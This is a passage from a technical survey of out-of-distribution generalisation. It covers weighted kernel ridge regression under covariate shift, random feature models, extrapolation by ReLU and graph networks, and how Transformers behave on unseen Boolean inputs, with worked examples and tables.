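Weighting therefore gives each training example its own ridge penalty. An example with weight 10 has a tenth of the usual penalty, so the predictor fits it more closely. At λ = 0 the weights disappear from the formula, so they have no effect on a model that interpolates. Its training errors are all zero, which leaves nothing to reweight. Interpolation made the IRMv1 penalty ineffective for a similar reason.

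Ma and colleagues warn that large weights increase the variance, but Chen and colleagues show that in high dimensions weighting can reduce it by acting as data-dependent regularisation. Their bound on the bias goes to zero when the penalty λ is well chosen, but near interpolation part of the bound stays at a fixed size whatever the weights.

Choosing the penalty is harder under covariate shift. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) reports that ordinary cross-validation, which measures error on held-out source examples, can be biased. It also reports that the weighted alternative is unstable, so researchers have looked for more robust versions of it.

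Weighted kernel regression is also computationally demanding on large datasets, since an exact solution for 100,000 examples requires a table with 10 billion entries. Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression*, build the predictor from similarities to a random subset of the training inputs, so a subset of 1,000 reduces the table to 100 million entries. They prove that a large enough subset preserves the best known rates, for bounded weights and for some unbounded ones.

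The same approach extends to label shift, including shifts in numerical labels. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) proves that weighted kernel ridge regression converges at the same rate under label shift as without it, and that the shift worsens only the constants.

When a learner has labelled examples from both the source and target distributions, combining them often helps little. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) derives the best possible worst-case rate for this setting. Outside a special regime where the two samples reinforce each other, that rate is essentially what the learner would get by training one predictor on each sample and keeping the better one.

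### Which shifts are harder

An exact formula can also show how model size affects robustness. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) studies Gaussian inputs whose covariance changes between training and test, with labels generated by a random linear function plus noise.

They begin with ordinary least squares, for which the expected test error with d inputs and n examples is

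σ² · d/(n − d − 1) · average of (test variance / training variance),

where the average runs over the directions in which the training inputs are uncorrelated. These ratios are the diagonal entries of the overlap matrix for a linear kernel. Suppose that a third of the directions are strong, with a training variance of 2, and the rest are weak, with a training variance of 0.5. All the test distributions below have the same total variance.

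| Test variance, strong directions | Test variance, weak directions | Error relative to no shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2.67 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.83 |

A learner estimates the function more accurately along strong directions, so moving test variance into weak directions raises the error. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore call a shift hard if the ratio of test to training variance never increases from weaker to stronger directions and the total variance does not fall. They call it easy if the ratio never decreases and the total variance does not rise. They use the same idea to compare two shifts.

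They then prove that the ordering carries over to random feature models when the numbers of examples, input dimensions and features all grow in proportion. If the training and test inputs have the same total variance, a harder shift gives a higher bias. It also gives a higher total error, provided that the label noise is below a threshold that depends on the network's nonlinearity.

Many pairs of shifts cannot be compared in this way. For instance, a shift might raise the variance in the strongest and weakest directions and lower it in between. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that the ranking of two such shifts can change with the network's width or nonlinearity, so no single measure of distance between distributions could rank them correctly for every model.

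### Width and the linear relation between the two errors

A model's accuracy on a new test set often rises linearly with its accuracy on the original one. Tripuraneni and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Recht and co-authors that each percentage point gained on CIFAR-10 tended to bring a gain of 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the test set. The same pattern appears in random feature models, and the error formula shows why.

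Take a model with n examples and m random features, where m is greater than n and there is almost no ridge penalty. Its test error has the form

A + C · n/(m − n).

A and C depend on the test distribution but not on the width m, so as the width grows, the errors on any two test distributions both fall linearly with n/(m − n). Plotting one error against the other therefore gives a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the two values of C. If the total variance is unchanged, the slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one.

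Suppose the error is 0.1 + 0.2n/(m − n) without a shift and 0.2 + 0.4n/(m − n) with one. Doubling the number of features, m, from 2n to 4n lowers the unshifted error from 0.30 to 0.17 and the shifted error from 0.60 to 0.33. The gap between them narrows from 0.30 to 0.17 but would never fall below 0.1, however wide the network became, so width reduces the extra error from this shift without removing it.

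Tripuraneni and colleagues compare their theory with published results for ImageNet classifiers. The slope was above 1 on greyscale images, a hard test set, and below 1 on images that human annotators had labelled consistently, an easy one. The match is only qualitative, because the theorem concerns the squared error of one kind of model at different widths, while the data are accuracies of many different networks. The relationship is also no longer linear when the model has fewer features than examples, though a small ridge penalty causes only a slight departure from the line.

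*Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) studies the related question of when a lower source risk implies a lower target risk, for linear predictors with a ridge penalty and other loss functions. The answer is generally impossible to calculate in finite dimensions, so the paper also works in a high-dimensional limit.

If the total variance is unchanged, the best ridge penalty in the random feature model becomes independent of the shift as the width goes to infinity, so a user could tune it on source data alone. For narrower models and hard shifts, tuning on source data can leave a peak in the target error at some widths. But in the analysis of Ma and colleagues, the best penalty falls as B grows if the eigenvalues fall like a power of j. The two results are compatible because Tripuraneni and colleagues average over random true functions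 that favour no direction. With the right penalty, ridge regression then gives the best possible estimate at every input, so the best penalty does not depend on how often each input occurs in the test data. Ma and colleagues choose the penalty for the worst true function, and which function is worst depends on the shift.

In this high-dimensional limit, the network can only learn linear functions, and its first layer has no structure. The model can therefore show the effect of width but not of convolution. Tripuraneni and colleagues mention that moving a character within an image typically hurts fully connected networks much more than convolutional ones. An ordering that ignores the architecture cannot express this difference.

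### Later results on linear models

*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) examines how a shift in the inputs affects the implicit ridge penalty that many weak directions create. With more parameters than examples, ridge regression converges at the same rate as without a shift if a few major directions still dominate the test inputs. This is consistent with the worked example, where moving test variance into the poorly learned direction increased the error.

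Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, looked for the best method when the learner knows both input covariances, which it could estimate from unlabelled data. They proved that one can get it by applying a linear transformation to the best estimator for the source. A standard optimisation program finds the transformation. The result holds for each particular pair of covariances, so it is more precise than a rate that depends only on B. They also gave conditions under which stochastic gradient descent with momentum is nearly optimal without any knowledge of the target. In some cases they described, the error falls slowly at first and then drops sharply beyond a critical number of examples.

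*Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues, 2025) extends the exact formulas for error at the end of training to the whole of training. For linear regression, it recovers the earlier results on shifted test inputs and shows how the error changes with each step of stochastic gradient descent. Its random feature model still does not include feature learning.

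### Neural networks with several sources

*Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network that learns from several sources at once. The sources may differ in input distribution, size and noise level, but the average label is the same function of the input in all of them. For example, surveys that sample age groups in different proportions fit this setting if people of a given age give the same average answer in every survey.

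Xu and colleagues prove that the sources together are worth an effective number of examples,

n_eff = Σⱼ n_j / [(1 + s_j)σ_j²],

where source j has n_j examples, noise variance σ_j² and a shift parameter s_j, which limits how widely its likelihood ratio varies. Suppose that one source has 10,000 examples, a noise variance of 1 and no shift, and another has 100,000 examples, a noise variance of 4 and a shift parameter of 9. The second source adds only 2,500 effective examples, for a total of 12,500.

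The error then falls as n_eff^(−2p/(2p+K)), up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do better in the worst case. Here p measures smoothness, and K is the number of inputs to each building block of the true function, which can be much smaller than the total number of inputs. For a function of 100 inputs built from blocks that each combine two numbers, with p = 2, the exponent is −2/3. A method that treated it as an arbitrary smooth function of 100 inputs would have an exponent of about −0.04, so its error would hardly fall with more data.

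The method minimises a weighted squared error over deep, sparse ReLU networks. The weights favour sources with little noise and inputs that are common in the target, with a cap on the likelihood ratio. Since a user rarely knows the noise or the ratios, Xu and colleagues also give an adaptive version that splits each source into three parts:

1. The first part provides estimates of how much the labels vary, which set the weights of the sources.
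2. The second part trains several networks with different caps on the likelihood ratio.
3. The third part selects the network with the lowest weighted error, using the same uncapped weights for all of them.

This version reaches the same rate if separate estimates of the likelihood ratios are accurate enough, which may require many unlabelled examples from the target.

Unlike the kernel results, this theorem covers networks whose internal features can change. It establishes a benefit of depth under covariate shift, which comes from the networks' ability to represent functions built from small blocks. But it assumes that the learner finds the network with the lowest weighted error, and does not show that gradient descent would find it.

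Xu and colleagues mention two 2026 methods for a single source. Yamamoto and Wainwright's method adds unlabelled target inputs to the training objective, and Wang's uses a model's own predictions on target inputs to choose the penalty in kernel ridge regression.

### What happens when the labelling function changes

Nearly all these results assume that a single function gives the average label for each input in every distribution, so having several sources only provides more information about that function. IRM, by contrast, needs environments in which the relation between features and label differs. The two training environments of Coloured MNIST would violate the assumption of Xu and colleagues' method, and nothing in the method would make it discard colour.

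*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) is an exception. It derives the limiting risk of ridge regression when the input covariance changes, when the coefficients of the true function change, and when both do. To see the effect of changing only the coefficients in the worked example, suppose that the learner still trains on labels x₁ + x₂, but the test labels are x₁ − x₂, with the same distribution of inputs. Always predicting 0 gives an error of 2. After 10 examples the expected error is 2.29, and with unlimited data it reaches 4. Under covariate shift, more source data reduced the error in every row of the table, but here it increases the error because the predictor learns the training coefficient of x₂ more accurately, and that coefficient has the opposite sign in the test labels.

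A formula of this kind can calculate how much the shift increases test error, given the new coefficients. It does not identify which coefficients will change, so it cannot replace the comparison between environments that IRM attempts.

The results also depend on how the source and target supports overlap. Ma and colleagues require the likelihood ratio to have a finite mean square, and Xu and colleagues require every source to cover the target's whole support. The formula of Canatar and colleagues contains no likelihood ratio, and one can evaluate it for test inputs that never occur in training, but doing so assumes that the eigenfunctions also describe the true function on those inputs.

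Under this assumption, the formula predicts the same error for kernels A and B in the cats-and-dogs example, because they have the same eigenvalues on red-pixel photos and the same overlap matrix on yellow-pixel ones. But only kernel A classifies the yellow-pixel photos correctly. The kernels differ in the sign of the learned eigenfunction on those photos, and the overlap matrix contains only its square. Predicting which kernel succeeds requires comparing how each one extends a function beyond the training inputs with how the true function behaves there.

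## Extrapolation by ReLU networks and graph neural networks

A model's architecture largely determines how it extrapolates to test inputs outside the training support. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked out how ReLU networks do this and used the result to explain why some graph neural networks extrapolate well.

### Straight lines away from the origin

Xu and colleagues prove that the output of a two-layer ReLU network, trained with the squared loss in the NTK regime, approaches a straight line along any ray from the origin. On the ray of points tv, where v is a unit vector, the slope comes within ε of a constant once t is of order 1/ε. The constant depends on the training data and on v, so the slope can differ between directions.

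The proof tracks which hidden units are on as the input tv moves out along a ray from the origin. A unit with weights w and bias b is on when w·x + b is positive, and its output is then linear in x. The features of the neural tangent kernel switch on and off with the same units, and the trained network is a weighted sum of these features. At the point tv, a unit is on if t(w·v) + b is positive. As t grows, the bias matters less, and the unit settles into the state given by the sign of w·v. If the weights and biases are independent standard Gaussians, the share of units that have not yet settled is arctan(1/t)/π, which is 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.32% at t = 100. Once the units stop switching, every feature is linear along the ray, and so is their weighted sum.

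Any ReLU network of finite size eventually becomes linear along any direction, because it has finitely many linear pieces. The theorem also gives the rate at which this happens, and in experiments it happened almost immediately outside the training data. Xu and colleagues trained networks of two and four layers on simple non-linear functions, in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each network they chose 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to 100 predictions along each, starting at the edge of the training data. In over 96% of cases the line explained more than 99% of the variance in the predictions.

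A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate correctly only when the target is nearly linear along rays from the origin. It failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots. The sum of absolute values |x₁| + … + |x_d| is linear along every such ray, despite its corner at the origin, and the network could extrapolate it, but only with suitable training settings.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, illustrate the failure with the function x², learned on [−3, 3]. Beyond 3, a ReLU network roughly continues the tangent, 6x − 9, which gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6 and 171 instead of 900 at x = 30. A sigmoid network, whose units have bounded outputs, instead levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the target is 40,000.

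An activation function that resembles the target function can help a network extrapolate. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks with the activation z² extrapolated quadratics well, but four-layer networks did not, because repeated squaring produces powers up to the eighth.

The theorem covers only the NTK regime. For networks whose features change, Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, express the expected prediction through gradient similarities between test and training inputs, accumulated over training. They report that gaps in the rank of these gradient features signal failed extrapolation, but they do not derive a simple shape like the straight line. Normalisation layers and bounded outputs also affect how networks extrapolate. Rocha and colleagues cite work by Kang and co-authors on eight datasets, where predictions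 drifted towards a constant instead of growing without limit as inputs became more unusual.

### When a linear target is recovered

A linear target is linear along every ray, but the network still has to learn the right slope for each one. A small example shows what this takes. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, the neural tangent kernel of two inputs at an angle θ is, up to a constant factor,

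k(x, x′) = ‖x‖‖x′‖ [sin θ + 2(π − θ) cos θ] / 2π.

Let the target be x₁ + x₂. One training set contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another also contains their negatives, (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

| Test input | Target | Trained on two points | Trained on four points |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.57 | 2 |
| (10, 10) | 20 | 15.7 | 20 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.14 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | −0.16 | −2 |

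Ordinary linear regression would need only two points. The network also needs their opposites because an input and its opposite never switch on the same unit, so the kernel between them is 0 and neither carries information about the other. The formula gives k(x, u) − k(x, −u) = x·u for every vector u of length 1, so with all four points the non-linear parts cancel and the kernel predictor equals the target everywhere.

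Xu and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs d. If the training set contains d perpendicular vectors and their opposites, the network recovers a linear target exactly. They confirm it with 100 randomly rotated training sets, and the test loss was zero up to rounding error.

A second theorem replaces these carefully chosen points with a condition on the training distribution. Its support must contain a connected set that crosses every ray from the origin, such as a sphere or a cube centred there. The prediction at any point, however far away, then converges to the linear target as the number of examples grows.

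Experiments with up to 32 inputs were consistent with this. The networks were trained on values between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10, and tested on ranges as wide as −50 to 50. The errors were small when the training data covered all directions, but much larger when one input was always 0.1 or when some inputs were always positive or always negative.

The red pixel in the cats-and-dogs example is an input with a fixed value. Xu and colleagues make the same connection for a dataset in which camels appear only in deserts. Because this dataset lacks some combinations of features, it fails the condition on directions, and the network may extrapolate incorrectly. This explains the harm done by spurious features without using causal concepts.

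### Graph networks that imitate an algorithm

Most useful targets are not linear, yet graph neural networks have solved some non-linear problems on graphs much larger than those they were trained on. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In each round, the network applies the same small ReLU network to every pair of neighbouring nodes, then combines the results at each node, usually by adding them. A final step, the readout, combines all the nodes into one output.

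Finding shortest paths shows how such a network can extrapolate. The Bellman–Ford algorithm keeps an estimate d(v) of the distance from the starting point to each node v, and repeatedly updates

d(u) = min over neighbours v of [d(v) + w(v, u)],

where w(v, u) is the length of the edge. Suppose u has one neighbour at distance 3, joined by an edge of length 4, and another at distance 5, joined by an edge of length 1. The candidates are 7 and 6, so d(u) is 6. If every length doubles, the candidates are 14 and 12, and d(u) is 12.

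If the graph network combines its neighbours' results by taking the minimum, the small network inside it only has to learn the addition d(v) + w(v, u). Addition is linear, so a ReLU network can extrapolate it to larger numbers. If the graph network adds the results instead, the small network has to compensate for the missing minimum, which requires a non-linear function. It can approximate that function within the training range, but outside that range it extrapolates linearly.

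Xu and colleagues generalise this into the hypothesis that a network can extrapolate if its architecture or input features already contain the task's non-linear steps, so that the learned parts need only be linear. They prove it for one simple problem, finding a graph's maximum degree (the largest number of neighbours that any node has). If all nodes have the same features, a graph network with one round of computation and a readout that takes the maximum learns this function exactly, provided that the training graphs are varied enough. For each graph, let D and D′ be the largest and smallest degrees, and let N and N′ be the numbers of nodes with those degrees. The vectors (D, D′, DN, D′N′) from the training graphs must span all four dimensions. Training only on cycles does not meet this condition, because a cycle of n nodes gives (2, 2, 2n, 2n), and such vectors span only two dimensions.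 A network that sums both over neighbours and in the readout cannot extrapolate this function well.

In the experiments, the training graphs had 20 to 30 nodes and the test graphs had 50 to 100. Networks with a maximum readout did better than those with a sum. They extrapolated well after training on trees, complete graphs (in which every pair of nodes is joined) or random graphs of many densities, and less well after training on cycles, ladders or graphs in which every node has four neighbours. The theorem does not explain the good result for complete graphs. All nodes of a complete graph have the same degree, so its vectors also span only two dimensions, and the theorem's condition is evidently not necessary for good extrapolation.

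For shortest paths, the networks trained on 10,000 graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths between 1 and 5. The test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes and edge lengths of up to 10. Networks that took the minimum extrapolated much better than networks that added, although the difference was smaller on graphs similar to the training set. Extrapolation also depended on the training graphs, with high errors after training on very sparse or very dense ones.

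This experiment has two limitations. First, distances and edge lengths are never negative, so the training data do not cover all directions, and the theorem on linear targets does not strictly apply to the small network. Second, Xu and colleagues trained and tested only on pairs of nodes that three rounds of computation could connect, so the test graphs and numbers were larger, but the algorithm never had to run for more steps.

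### Moving the non-linearity into the inputs

The non-linear step can also go into the input features. Xu and colleagues trained a graph network to predict the motion of three bodies under gravity. The bodies were at least 30 metres apart in the training data and 1 to 20 metres apart in one test. The pull between two bodies is nine times as strong at 10 metres as at 30. The network did not extrapolate well from masses, positions and velocities alone, but it did better when each edge also carried the mass of the other body times its direction, divided by the square of the distance. This feature made the remaining task linear, though it added no information because the network could have computed it from the other inputs.

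In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) used a simpler target to isolate the effect of the inputs. They trained a network to compute sin x on examples between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. The network had five hidden layers of tanh units, so the theorem on ReLU networks does not cover it. They measured the average absolute error as a percentage of the target's average size, so always answering 0 would give an error of 100%.

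| Input to the network | Error inside the training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| (sin x, cos x) | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The second representation places x and x + 2π at the same point on a circle, so every test input coincides with a training input and the network no longer has to extrapolate. The task also becomes very easy, because the answer is one of the two input coordinates.

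The training data alone do not justify this choice of inputs. The first five terms of the Taylor series of sin x, a polynomial of degree 9, differ from it by less than 0.01 between −π and π. At 3π the polynomial is about 796 and the sine is 0. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how reliably a learner can tell two such candidates apart. Suppose their typical difference on the training range is ε, and the learner has n examples with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Then no selection method, including cross-validation, can guarantee a probability above Φ(√n ε/2σ) of choosing correctly whichever candidate is true, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With ε = 0.001, σ = 1 and 10,000 examples, this limit is 52%.

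A model can extrapolate poorly even in suitable coordinates. Kepler's third law makes the logarithm of a planet's orbital period a linear function of the logarithms of its orbit's size and its star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on exoplanets with small orbits and tested them on exoplanets with larger ones. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 60.9%, not much better than its 79.0% with the original quantities.

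Input features that are only partly right can give larger errors than the raw inputs. In a test with four interacting periodic inputs, using the correct sine and cosine features for only some of them gave errors between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 for the raw inputs. In a related test, features with a frequency 10% too low had a slightly lower error than the correct features on data like the training data, but about 30 times the correct features' error out of distribution. Comparing the two on held-out training data would therefore have favoured the wrong features.

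The method can also work on images. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to find tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and tested it on images from a fourth, which stained its samples differently. The probability that the network scored a random tumour image higher than a random normal one was 0.998 on the training hospitals and 0.754 on the new one. Converting all the images to a common stain, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, raised the second figure to 0.984. Simply standardising the colour channels of each image raised it to 0.987, so the gain did not require the physical model.

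### How symmetry brings back a seen input

A built-in symmetry has a similar effect to the circle. If a transformation changes neither the network's output nor the true label, the error stays the same even when the transformed input is far outside the training support, as with translated images and a shift-invariant kernel. In the cats-and-dogs example, averaging either kernel over the pixel's two colours removes every term that contains p and leaves 1 + a·ss′. When trained on the red-pixel cat and dog with λ close to zero, both averaged kernels give +1 for a yellow-pixel cat. Before the averaging, only kernel A classified it as a cat. But the designer has to know that the pixel's colour is irrelevant.

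In many problems the output should move with the input rather than stay the same, a property called equivariance. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (Mohseni, Duffield and Wong, 2026) studies it in neural processes, networks that predict an unknown function's values from a set of observed points. A neural process is translation-equivariant if shifting the observed points and the query by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged. This holds when the network uses positions only through their differences. Observations between 12 and 18 with a query at 14 then pose the same problem as observations between −3 and 3 with a query at −1.

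Mohseni and colleagues trained nine kinds of neural process on inputs in [−3, 3) and then shifted the inputs by 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. At shifts of 6 or more, the test range did not overlap the training range. The exactly equivariant models stayed accurate at every shift, whether they used convolutions or attention. One approximately equivariant model also remained stable. The accuracy of the others fell sharply, except for one whose accuracy on periodic functions was already poor because it had learned to predict the overall average.

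Such stability requires a stationary process, meaning that the functions have the same statistical properties everywhere. If they tended to rise with x, an equivariant model would miss the trend. Translation equivariance also gives no guarantee when the inputs are stretched by a factor of two, because that changes the differences between positions.

### What the designer has to know

Rocha and colleagues propose a general criterion for all these cases. However well a model fits within its training range, it generalises to an input outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses there has the same structure as the mechanism that produced the data. The training data must also determine the function. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but it will not continue the pattern after training on only three.

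Applying the criterion means tracing the path from the input to the quantity of interest and looking for fitted components along it. In a translation-equivariant network, no fitted component takes absolute position as input, so the result is exact under shifts. The fitted components do use the differences between positions, so the network can become inaccurate when those differences change.

This criterion is reasonable for exact answers but too strict for useful generalisation. Kernel A's original output for the yellow-pixel cat was +0.67 instead of the correct +1, but it still gave the correct class. The criterion is also hard to apply in advance, because checking it requires knowing the mechanism that generated the data.

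Rocha and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that a person supplies the structure in every known remedy. In the examples here, someone had to know that shortest paths involve a minimum, that the sine has a period of 2π, or that a process is stationary. Learning such structure is unreliable even when the network can represent it. Aguilar and colleagues gave a transformer and two other sequence models a task in which the label depended only on the position within a repeating cycle. The average error beyond the training length was at most 0.22% with position features of exactly the right period, but between about 5.5% and 99% with every alternative they tried, including features whose frequencies the network could adjust during training.

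Data from several environments might help to find the structure. Xu and colleagues suggest that learning an invariance could in effect widen the training range by letting the model ignore irrelevant variation, but they do not test this. Aguilar and colleagues come closest to finding structure this way, using a validation set from just outside the training range. For the sine function, this set picked the right features from a list of four in all 300 trials, while cross-validation inside the range picked them in 81%, but the list already included the right features. Their tumour experiment had data from three training hospitals, but they took the stain correction from the physics of dyes rather than from differences between the hospitals.

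## Which function is learned when several fit the data

If the training data leave out part of the input domain, many functions fit the data perfectly but disagree on the missing part. Training produces one of these functions, and theorists have worked out which one for a few models. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) does this for inputs made of bits. In its setting, called generalisation on the unseen, the learner fits the correct labels for every input in one part of the domain, then has to label the rest. Sampling error plays no role, so the result depends only on which perfectly fitting function training produces.

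### The minimum-degree interpolator

Let each input be a string of d bits, each equal to +1 or −1. Every function of such strings has a unique Fourier–Walsh expansion, a weighted sum of products of bits:

f(x) = Σ_T c_T · (product of the bits x_i with i in T),

where T runs over all sets of positions. The coefficient c_T is the average of f(x) times the product over all 2^d strings. For example, the majority vote of three bits is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. The degree of a product is the number of bits in it, and a function's degree is that of its largest product, here 3.

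Suppose x₂ = 1 throughout training. The functions x₁ and x₁x₂ then agree on every training input, and a preference for low degree selects x₁. This choice is right everywhere if the labels come from x₁, but wrong on every input with x₂ = −1 if they come from x₁x₂. The training data are the same in both cases, so whether the preference helps or hurts depends on the true function.

To compare functions, Abbe and colleagues add up the squared coefficients at each degree and list the totals, starting with the highest degree. For the majority vote, this "degree profile" is ¼, 0, ¾, 0. They compare profiles at the highest degree first and use lower degrees only to break ties. The minimum-degree interpolator is the function with the smallest profile among those that fit the training data. There is only one, because if two different functions had the same smallest profile, their average would also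 fit and would have a smaller one.

The majority vote shows what this function can look like. Suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. Then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is always 0, and adding x₃/2 times this expression to the majority function changes no training label. It does cancel the product of three bits, leaving

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

When the first two voters both vote −1, the formula equals 2x₃ − 1. The correct answer is −1, but the formula gives −3 if the third voter agrees with them and +1 if the third voter disagrees, which lets one voter overrule the other two.

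### Models that provably learn it

Abbe and colleagues prove that a random feature model converges to the minimum-degree interpolator. Gradient descent that starts with all output weights at zero ends at the smallest weights that fit the data, and high-degree products need large weights. With d input bits, giving coefficient c to a product of k bits costs roughly c²d^k in squared weights. In the example with x₂ = 1, every mixture (1 − α)x₁ + αx₁x₂ fits, at a cost of about

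(1 − α)²d + α²d².

The mixture with the lowest penalty has α = 1/(d + 1), which is 6% with 15 bits and 0.1% with 1,000. The model therefore learns x₁ exactly only as the number of bits goes to infinity. The theorem also requires the number of random features to go to infinity before the number of bits does, and the true function to depend on a fixed number of bits.

The same calculation in the cats-and-dogs example gives α = 1/6 for kernel A but 5/6 for kernel B, so not all kernels favour low-degree functions. Random features favour them when their eigenvalues fall with degree, which depends on the nonlinearity. With a polynomial such as (1 + z)⁶, the eigenvalues fall up to degree 6, but z² gives single bits no advantage over pairs. ReLU is in between. Abbe and colleagues trained models on x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅ with x₀ fixed at 1. The polynomial model dropped x₀ from both terms. The ReLU model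 dropped it from the first, but for the second gave equal weight to x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅.

Abbe and colleagues' other proofs concern linear networks. These can represent only a constant plus a weighted sum of individual bits, so the effect of a frozen bit can be fitted by either that bit's weight or the constant. When the initial weights are tiny, the constant in the output layer changes quickly while everything else barely moves, so the constant fits the effect. They prove this for diagonal networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights, and for two-layer fully connected networks whose output weights start large enough relative to the first layer. For deeper fully connected networks, it is a conjecture supported by experiments. If the frozen bit has coefficient c in the true function, the learned function is off by 2c whenever that bit flips.

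### What Transformers do

The evidence for Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained encoder-only Transformers, in which every position can draw on every other, on strings of 15 bits, each +1 or −1. One task was to learn the product x₀x₁ from training data that excluded every input where both bits are −1. The Transformer learned a function very close to the minimum-degree interpolator, x₀ + x₁ − 1, which matches x₀x₁ on the training inputs but equals −3 instead of +1 on the excluded ones.

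In another task, the true function was the sum of all 15 products of three neighbouring bits on a circle, and training left out strings whose first three bits are all −1. Rotating the circle leaves the true function unchanged, but not the minimum-degree interpolator. The Transformer still learned the interpolator. Its mean squared error was 8.14, about what the interpolator would give, since it is off by 8 on one string in eight. Adding a penalty for outputs that change when the bits are reordered reduced the error to 0.95. The penalty covered all reorderings, although only some leave the true function unchanged, so even an approximate symmetry can counteract the preference for the minimum-degree interpolator.

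Ordinary fully connected networks with four hidden layers showed the preference more weakly and kept part of the high-degree term. Higher learning rates could increase the amount they kept.

A preference for low-degree functions would also explain why networks often fail on problems longer than those in training. One example is the parity function, the product of all 15 bits, when the training strings have at most ten −1s. A function of degree 10 fits these strings. Abbe and colleagues prove that the minimum-degree interpolator has a mean squared error above a million, whereas always answering 0 gives an error of 1. In their experiments with a fully connected network, the weight on the full product shrank as the training strings contained fewer −1s.

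Later work has still not fully proved what has been observed. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves that Transformers generalise on low-degree functions with few terms, but the proof assumes an idealised learner that finds solutions of low sharpness, meaning that the loss rises slowly when the weights change. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) uses four of Abbe and colleagues' tasks to study whether Transformers follow the minimum-degree rule or preserve the interactions in the true function.

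### Transformers that break the rule

Small changes to the architecture can weaken the preference. Abbe and colleagues replaced full attention with causal attention, in which each position can draw only on earlier ones, and removed the position embeddings that tell the network where each bit is. They then trained the network on products of two bits out of 16, with one of the two fixed at 1. The minimum-degree rule predicts a weight of 0 on the product.

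| True function | Fixed bit | Weight on the product, no position embeddings | Weight on the product, with position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀x₁ | x₀ | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| x₀x₁ | x₁ | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| x₁₄x₁₅ | x₁₄ | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| x₁₄x₁₅ | x₁₅ | 0.47 | 0.01 |

The position of the fixed bit matters because causal attention treats positions differently. The theory of degree cannot account for this, since degree is the number of bits in a product and does not depend on where they are.

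In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) found a task on which the rule fails completely. The input is 20 bits, now written as 0 and 1, and the label is 1 only if all of them are 1. Half the training inputs are all ones, and the rest have a single 0 among the first 15 positions, so the last five bits are always 1 in training. In the test data, the single 0 is among those last five.

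The minimum-degree interpolator ignores bits that never vary in training. Here it is the sum of the first 15 bits minus 14. This equals 1 on every test input, so it is correct only on the half that are all ones. A decoder-only Transformer, which uses causal attention, reached 100% accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one Transformer layer. They propose that a Transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. A single line can search the whole input for a 0, while a program that ignores the last five bits would need an extra step. The explanation is specific to Transformers, and Zhou and colleagues report that the result does not hold for fully connected networks.

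Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case, because all 20 bits affect the label. They trained a Transformer on the product of four bits with one of them fixed at 1. It almost recovered the full product when there were no other bits, but it learned the lower-degree function when a few irrelevant bits were added. This makes the reply plausible, although a product and a conjunction may not behave alike. The conjunction task also had only 16 distinct training inputs, far fewer than the other experiments, which trained on nearly the whole domain.

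Program length is hard to use as a predictor because finding the shortest program that fits a dataset is probably intractable, but it has been useful for redesigning tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, transformers did no better than chance on parity for strings at least five symbols longer than those in training. Having the network output the running parity at each step, with labels marking each position, made a short RASP-L program possible. Networks trained this way on strings of up to 40 symbols solved strings of length 50 perfectly.

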